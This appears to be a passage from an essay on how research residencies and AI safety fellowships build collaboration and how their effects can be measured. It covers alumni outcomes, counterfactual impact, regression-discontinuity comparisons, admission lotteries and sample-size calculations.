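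| Opening tutorials | Clashes between conference talks | People learn from talks; the effect on collaboration is untested |
| Pairing junior and senior people | Comparison of conference attendees | Juniors gain most from meeting people |
| Tea, building design and joint seminars for two themes | Mainly custom | Plausible and mostly cheap |

Tea and joint seminars cost little, so the lack of trials is no reason to drop them. Chai and Freeman cite earlier studies in which the layout of offices and laboratories influenced how much people interacted. Designing a building for chance meetings is expensive, but a new residency can get much of the benefit by renting one floor instead of two and putting the coffee in the middle.

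A residency of thirty people could run its first month roughly like this. In the first week, residents would give the tutorials themselves, each group explaining its methods to the others. In the second, everyone would present a one-page poster, with people assigned to rooms at random. For the rest of the month, the organisers would schedule only a daily lunch and a weekly seminar. They would set aside some money for groups that formed during the stay to meet again afterwards.

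Assigning rooms at random would help the residency test whether sharing a room leads residents to work together. With two rooms of fifteen, 210 pairs would share a room and 225 would not. If 5% of the separated pairs later worked together and sharing a room raised this to 8%, the organisers would expect about 11 joint projects among the separated pairs and 17 among the pairs who shared a room. That difference could easily be chance, so several residencies would have to run the same session and combine their results.

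### Resolution's case for one building

The founders of Resolution, a new AI safety non-profit first called Sequent, argue that science progresses fastest when very talented researchers are "in the same building, talking regularly". Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, leads the organisation, which brings together researchers from that institute and from Timaeus, Daniel Murfet's research group. It plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and a large office in Berkeley.

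They give two main reasons for working together: contact reveals connections between research areas that people would otherwise miss, and a single organisation gathers the few people best placed to do the work. Their main example is their own collaboration. Timaeus uses singular learning theory to study when during training it is best to intervene in a model. The government team works on scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that are becoming more capable than their supervisors, and this may show what the intervention should aim for.

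The studies support part of this. Two groups with different methods and a common problem are much like the partly overlapping pairs at Harvard, who gained most in the long run. Cancelling the conference also mainly prevented collaborations between people at different institutions. If the founders are right that the connections between their areas are easy to miss, bringing together people from those areas is a sensible way to find them.

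But the evidence doesn't show that sharing a building speeds up science overall. Conferences changed who people worked with without clearly changing how much they produced, and pairs who had shared a room at Harvard published no more together on average. Pairs from the same hospital were more likely to apply for a grant together, and this difference was about three times the effect of sharing a room for an evening. However, colleagues in one hospital also share managers, patients and friends, so the difference can't be attributed to the building. None of the studies tests what happens when an organisation gathers exceptionally talented people for years, as Resolution wants to do.

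The founders' example also supports the opposite conclusion, because the two teams discovered how well their work fitted together while they were at separate organisations. Resolution will also have staff working remotely from London and Melbourne. This may work well for people who already know their colleagues, but new remote staff would probably benefit from spending their first month or two in Berkeley.

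The founders also argue that if superintelligence is a few years away, separate organisations that exchange ideas only every six months will have few exchanges. Over three years they would have six, whereas a monthly seminar would provide 36. This is a good argument for talking more often, but two organisations could hold a monthly seminar without merging. A shared building doesn't guarantee frequent contact either. Resolution's research directors will each have substantial autonomy over their area's direction, culture and hiring, so the areas could easily end up working separately. The Newton Institute's two programmes in 2019 shared a building and still scheduled a joint seminar.

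Resolution's hiring plans leave out the people who seem to gain most from this kind of contact. The founders don't currently plan to recruit researchers who still need substantial mentoring, and they acknowledge that this may reduce those researchers' opportunities. They have asked for ideas about posts for younger researchers with their own research agendas. A few three-to-six-month visiting places in the Berkeley office, each with a named senior researcher to talk to, would be a cheap way to start.

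## Following up and judging the results

Much of a residency's effect comes after the residents have left. Two people may take two years to finish a proof they started there, and someone who came to try a new subject may drop it within a month of going home. A residency therefore needs a way to stay in touch with people and find out whether the stay made a difference.

### Keeping in touch

The Isaac Newton Institute runs follow-on workshops, usually at least a year after the original programme, to review how the field has changed. It held two in 2023–24, according to its report for that year. The gap can be much longer. The institute reported that more than 200 people took part in a 2023 follow-on to a 2018 programme on homotopy theory, a branch of topology.

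Participants also arrange follow-ups elsewhere, which cost the first host nothing. The Isaac Newton Institute's *Annual Report 2015-16* mentions a workshop at the Banff research station, held two years after a programme on geometry, and a 2016 programme in Barcelona that continued an earlier one on set theory.

Small groups need less help. According to the Isaac Newton Institute's *Scientific report* on an algebra programme, two groups of three had already scheduled their next meetings. For larger groups, *Networks Supported by HIMR/INI* describes modest two-year grants from the Newton Institute and the Heilbronn Institute for Mathematical Research, also in Britain, to networks that usually span several universities. Princeton's Summer Collaborators programme, which hosts small groups for short stays, would suit former Members with an unfinished project. Santa Fe's external faculty appointments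 give researchers a lasting reason to return.

The Isaac Newton Institute's work on epidemics is a good argument for keeping a community together. The institute ran programmes on the subject in 1993 and 2013 and held a follow-up meeting in 2014. When the pandemic began in 2020, its director could turn to the organisers of past programmes, and the institute says its new programme built on the strong existing community. Anyone who judged the 2013 programme in 2015 would have missed its contribution to the 2020 programme, which was probably its most valuable result.

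AI safety programmes stay in touch with some alumni by bringing them back as mentors. Aryan Bhatt was a fellow on Astra, went on to run a team at the non-profit Redwood Research, and is now an Astra mentor, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, has been both a fellow and a mentor at MATS. These mentors know what fellows find difficult. But only people who found work in the field can come back this way, and those between grants would probably gain more from an invitation. A three-day reunion a year after each cohort would include them too.

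### Where people go next

Most visitors to the four institutes return to a university post, so the institutes rarely have to find them work. One of the Newton Institute's schemes for people without a permanent post also provides the job that follows the visit. Its postdoctoral fellows, funded by the Simons Foundation, spend four to six months at the institute and the rest of a twelve-month fellowship in another British mathematics department. Seventeen people had received the fellowship by 2024.

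Many AI safety residents have no post to return to. Programmes usually give them more time, and about 75% of MATS fellows continue into its funded extension. Constellation, which runs Astra, expects many fellows to join mentors' organisations and introduces others to employers in its network. It advises fellows who want to start an organisation on hiring and fundraising, and runs an incubator that provides funding.

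Many alumni depend on further grants. MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and analysed 106 of the 123 responses. About 49 of those 106 alumni had received funding after the programme, and the true number may be higher because the analysis counted missing answers as a no. MATS also opens the Bridge track of its Residency to former fellows who are "temporarily unable to join a frontier lab", meaning one of the companies that build the most advanced models.

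Some of those companies run fellowships. Fellows in the Anthropic Fellows Program work for four months on research questions that fit the company's priorities, and choose from projects that its mentors propose. According to Anthropic, more than 35% of the fellows in past cohorts went on to work full-time on safety at the company.

A Princeton membership succeeds if the Member does good work, and Members normally return to the same department afterwards. A programme that has to find its people jobs becomes partly a recruitment scheme. Its staff have a reason to prefer applicants whom employers already want, such as good engineers, over people with unusual theoretical ideas, who are harder to place.

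Suppose a professor spends a semester at MAISI, goes home, and for the next ten years gives a third of their time and two PhD students to alignment. This would be an excellent result, but a programme that counts only full-time safety jobs would record it as a failure. A residency for established academics should track how much time former residents spend on safety rather than who employs them.

A four-month fellowship at a company lets employer and fellow try each other out, and safety researchers inside a company can study models that outsiders can't. But a fellow who hopes to be hired may avoid a project that could embarrass the host. Funders also disagree about whether company jobs are good outcomes. A comment on the forum post *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* describes well-paid industry roles as "centrally responsible for the risk" that the field works on. Programmes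 could help funders judge by reporting separately how many alumni go to companies, non-profits, universities and government.

### What the institutes count

The Newton Institute's annual reports mainly give attendance figures: the numbers of participants, days, seminars and countries, and the shares of women and early-career researchers. Between 2015–16 and 2023–24, the number of programme participants rose from 518 to 821 and annual spending rose from £2.4 million to £6.6 million. These figures don't measure whether the mathematics improved.

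Attendance is still a reasonable measure for some purposes. In 2015 EPSRC, the research council that provides the institute's core grant, compared such institutes to national laboratories and large shared facilities. A telescope is probably worth its cost if good astronomers keep asking to use it, but a residency that promises to reduce a risk needs evidence beyond demand for places.

Papers seem closer to the purpose, but they are hard to count consistently. Abrahams reported about 350 papers from a four-year grant cycle and left out any that didn't acknowledge the institute. With roughly 500 programme participants a year, that is about one paper for every six people. The count probably misses some papers that resulted from a stay and includes others that people would have written anyway.

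The number of preprints, papers released before journal review, also depends on the subject and on participants' publishing habits. The 2015 programme on set theory had 91 participants and produced 36 preprints. The five programmes that ran between August 2019 and March 2020 together added only 20 to the institute's preprint series. The pandemic cut two of those five short, and participants may have released papers elsewhere, so the difference is weak evidence about the programmes' quality.

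Institutes can ask participants about new collaborations in an exit survey. The survey after the 2015 geometry programme gave evidence of "numerous new interactions and collaborations", and the organisers of the 2023 programme on living matter reported that most participants had started new ones. But nobody can know on the last day which collaborations will last, so asking the same questions two years later would be more useful.

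Public funders ask what their money achieved for the country. The British government allocated an extra £124 million to mathematics between 2020 and March 2023. UKRI's *Appendix A Specification* (2023), the national research funder's brief for an evaluation, lists the expected outcomes as more internationally competitive mathematics and, in the long term, more skilled people and foundational knowledge for the economy. An evaluator starting in 2023 could look for improvements in mathematics but would be years too early to measure the effect on the economy.

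In July 2022 the Council for the Mathematical Sciences, which speaks for mathematicians, commissioned the freelance consultant Joanna Jordan to analyse how the extra money affected institutes, small grants and the supply of people. The funding helped three institutes, including the Newton Institute, to do more, according to the Newton Gateway to Mathematics (2023), the Newton Institute's outreach arm. The council is a natural choice to describe how mathematicians used the money, but not to judge whether it was well spent.

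### Who gets the credit for Fermat's Last Theorem?

On 23 June 1993, at the end of three lectures at the Newton Institute, Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had been trying to prove for more than 350 years. The institute was less than a year old. Wiles had worked on the proof for about seven years, mostly alone and in secret at Princeton University. Reviewers then found a serious gap, which Wiles repaired in 1994 with help from Richard Taylor, and the proof was published in 1995.

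In 1993, Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem at the Isaac Newton Institute, but he had begun the work elsewhere. It would therefore count among the institute's results if the measure were where results were announced, but not if it were where they were begun. The institute contributed by gathering an expert audience and giving Wiles a date to work towards, but he would very probably have announced the proof somewhere else that year.

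A residency can avoid most of this confusion by asking former residents whether they started each paper before the stay, during it, or afterwards with someone they met there. Papers started before the stay would still earn the residency some credit, since a visit can help people finish them, but not credit for the original ideas.

Credit for an organisation is even harder to assign than credit for a theorem. MATS lists Resolution among the organisations its researchers have founded. But Resolution's leader and much of its team come from the UK AI Security Institute, so the British government could claim it too. If each sponsor counts the whole organisation, the field's total will include it more than once.

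Founders' accounts are more informative, because founders can say what would not have happened without the programme. Hobbhahn says Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean say they began working with Daniel Kokotajlo through Astra, and that the scenario they started there became *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of how advanced AI might develop. These claims are specific enough for an outsider to check. But programmes choose which stories to publish, so these accounts can't show how often such things happen.

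### The figures that AI safety programmes publish

MATS, Constellation and Anthropic all publish figures on what became of their fellows.

| Programme | Published figure | People counted | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS fellowship | About 80% work directly in AI safety or security | Alumni; 446 people had taken part | Winter 2025–26 |
| MATS fellowship | Around 10% have co-founded an AI safety start-up | Same | Winter 2025–26 |
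| Astra Fellowship | Over 80% work full-time in AI safety | First cohort, size not given | Early 2026 |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Over 65% have published work from the fellowship | More than 200 people since early 2025 | Autumn 2026 |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Over 35% joined Anthropic | Past cohorts, size not given | Autumn 2026 |

Without the cohort sizes, readers can't tell how precise the percentages are. If Astra's first cohort had 20 people and 16 now work in safety, the share is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. The claims also differ in what they measure. *Astra fellowship*, a forum post from spring 2026, says that 80% "landed" full-time safety roles after the programme, whereas Constellation says that more than 80% are working in them now. The second claim is stronger, because some people who find a job in the field later leave it.

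Publication rates depend on how long people have had to publish. In the MATS survey, 56 of the 73 respondents from older cohorts (77%) had published something since the programme, compared with 12 of the 33 from the two latest (36%). Anthropic's 65% rate may also rise as recent fellows finish papers. The Anthropic programme originally lasted six months, and Anthropic aimed for every fellow to have a paper as first or joint first author by the end. About a third of fellows, and perhaps more, have so far fallen short of that aim.

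The MATS survey results also depend heavily on definitions and on who replies. By its counts, about 101 of the 106 respondents worked at an AI safety organisation and about 86 at a leading AI company. At least 81 people must therefore be in both groups, so it is unclear what either category means. The survey's written summary gives a lower figure for safety organisations, 50–80% or more. Only about three in ten alumni took part, and MATS warns that respondents tend to be the engaged and successful ones.

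Large totals are no more helpful. Between the winter of 2025–26 and the following August, the number of MATS fellows grew from 446 to more than 630 and their papers from over 150 to over 215, which is about one paper for every three fellows on both dates. Citations more than doubled, from 7,400 to 17,000, but old papers keep collecting citations, so the total would have risen even if the latest cohorts had done nothing.

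Mentors' ratings are another possible measure, since mentors see the work closely. MATS reports that its mentors' average rating has stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts. Ratings for different qualities rise and fall together, as if mentors formed one overall impression and marked everything to match. Such scores can help compare fellows within a cohort, but they would reveal little about whether the whole programme got better or worse.

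### What would have happened anyway

All these figures describe what happened to fellows after a programme. The programme's effect is the difference between those outcomes and what would have happened to the same people without it, which researchers call the counterfactual. Selective programmes choose able applicants who are already keen on the field, and many of them would have entered it anyway.

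The published figure of 80% of fellows ending up in the field doesn't show how many would have entered it anyway, and the cost per person added depends heavily on that number. A MATS fellow in summer 2026 received $27,000 in stipend and compute. If none of the 80% would have entered the field without the programme, each person added cost about $34,000. If 60% of fellows would have entered anyway, the programme added only 20 people per hundred fellows, at $135,000 each. If 75% would have, the cost rises to $540,000 each. The true costs are higher because these sums leave out housing, meals, travel and staff.

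Some of the gain may also come at other applicants' expense. Asked how MATS had helped them, 32 respondents named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from a mentor. Skills add to what the field can do, but a stronger CV or a good reference may only move its owner ahead of another applicant for the same job. If a company has ten safety posts and plenty of good candidates, a fellowship changes who gets them but not how many people work on safety.

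Comparing programmes doesn't separate a programme's effect from differences in its participants and format. The forum comment on MATS suggests a long-term study of several training programmes, including SPAR. SPAR is remote and part-time, pays no stipend, and took about 300 people in its latest round, roughly three times as many as MATS. The commenter would bet that the average SPAR participant has less impact than the average MATS fellow, but admits that there may be plenty of other explanations. MATS fellows might do better because MATS is a better programme, because it picks stronger people, or because three months of full-time work achieves more than part-time work.

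### Comparing people on either side of the cut

A fairer comparison is between applicants who were narrowly admitted and those who were narrowly rejected. Reviewers' scores are so noisy that applicants ranked 118th and 123rd are probably about equally promising. If those admitted are much more likely to be in the field three years later, the programme is the most likely reason.

An analyst would plot each applicant's later outcome against their selection score, fit a line on each side of the admission cut-off, and measure the jump between the two lines at the cut-off. The lines allow for the fact that applicants with higher scores tend to do better anyway. This method, called regression discontinuity, needs the scores, a clear cut-off and follow-up of the people who missed it, but selectors don't have to change how they admit people.

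The cut-off has to decide who gets a place. In summer 2026, MATS used a composite score to choose about 600 people for the last stage of its main track. Mentors almost never ranked those near the bottom of this group, so hardly anyone just above the cut-off got in, and comparing them with the people just below it would show little about the fellowship. The useful cut-off falls between the last people to receive one of the roughly 120 offers and the first of the 63 or so on the waiting list.

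Selectors can also spoil the comparison by moving favourites across the cutoff. If a panel knows that the cutoff will fall after the thirtieth name and promotes somebody it likes from 32nd place, the people just above the cutoff are no longer like those just below it. The panel could prevent this by recording its final scores before anyone knows where the cutoff will fall.

The result applies only to borderline applicants. An outstanding applicant might gain more from the programme, or less because others would have helped them anyway. But borderline applicants are the right group to study if a funder is deciding whether to pay for ten more places, because those places would go to people like them.

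### Drawing lots among borderline applicants

A lottery gives a more reliable estimate of a programme's effect. The panel admits the clearly strong applicants, rejects the clearly weak ones, and draws lots among the rest for the remaining places. On average, the winners and losers of the draw start out alike in ability, ambition, connections and everything else, including things nobody measured. Economists have used randomised waiting lists to study American charter schools, farm training for former fighters in Liberia and job training for unemployed people in Turkey. Each had more applicants than places, as AI safety programmes do.

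The lottery applies only to applicants the selectors can't choose between, and the programme can make that group as small as it likes, which answers any objection that a lottery wastes the selectors' judgement. Applicants may dislike being left to chance, though losing a draw is arguably easier to accept than a rejection that implies they weren't good enough. The programme should tell applicants in advance that it will draw lots.

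Applicants who don't win a place will be the first to lose touch, because they owe the programme nothing, and this could distort the results. The programme could pay them to answer a short survey, and have someone who doesn't know who won a place check public profiles for both groups.

Some applicants who lose the lottery will get in next time, since returning applicants did better than first-timers in MATS's data. Others will join Astra, Iliad or a company fellowship. The lottery therefore measures the effect of one programme in a field that has several, which is what that programme's funder needs to know, but not the effect of having such programmes at all.

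Waiting lists cause a subtler error. If staff go down a randomly ordered list until they fill the places, the last person to receive an offer is always someone who accepts. The group that received offers therefore contains slightly too many people who were keen to come, which can matter when the list is short. The simplest remedy is to compare everyone who received an offer in the first round, whether or not they accepted, with everyone else in the draw.

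### How many people a test needs

Suppose a residency wants to find out whether it raises the share of people still working on safety two years later from 60% to 80%. It accepts a 5% risk of seeing an effect when there is none (5% significance) and wants an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real (80% power). The standard formula for the number of people in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4] / (0.8 − 0.6)²

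The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The square is about 7.85, the bracket is 0.40 and the last term is 0.04, so n is about 7.85 × 0.40 / 0.04 = 78.5. Rounding up, the residency needs 79 people who won places and 79 who didn't.

If the residency filled all 30 of its yearly places by lottery, it would need nearly three years to fill the winning group. If it drew lots for only ten places a year and chose the other twenty residents itself, it would need eight years. The last outcomes would come in two years after that.

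A smaller effect takes far longer to detect. Telling 80% from 70% requires 291 people in each group by the same formula, which is almost ten years of intake for a programme that fills all 30 places by lot. If 10% of lottery winners decline their places and 30% of losers join a similar programme, the gap between the groups shrinks from 20 percentage points to about 12, and the number needed in each group rises from 79 to about 220. Comparing people on either side of a score cut-off typically needs about three times as many people as a lottery, because the analysis has to separate the effect of the place from the effect of the score.

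A large training fellowship could do this much sooner. If MATS drew lots for 40 of its 120 offers among 80 borderline applicants in each of two cohorts, it would have 80 winners and 80 losers. Mentors rank their own applicants, so MATS would have to draw lots separately within each mentor's list, for example between the last applicant who would get an offer and the first who would not. Smaller residencies could pool their lottery results if they agreed on one definition of working on safety and one date for checking who was doing so.

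Until then, a residency with 30 places can use a much cheaper method, which is to write to the 30 applicants who came closest to getting in, two years after each round, and ask what they are working on. Comparing them with the residents will be biased, usually in the residency's favor, because the panel rated the residents higher. If, after several rounds, the people it turned away are about as likely to be working on safety as the people it took, the residency has probably done little to bring people into the field, and would have to be justified by its research.
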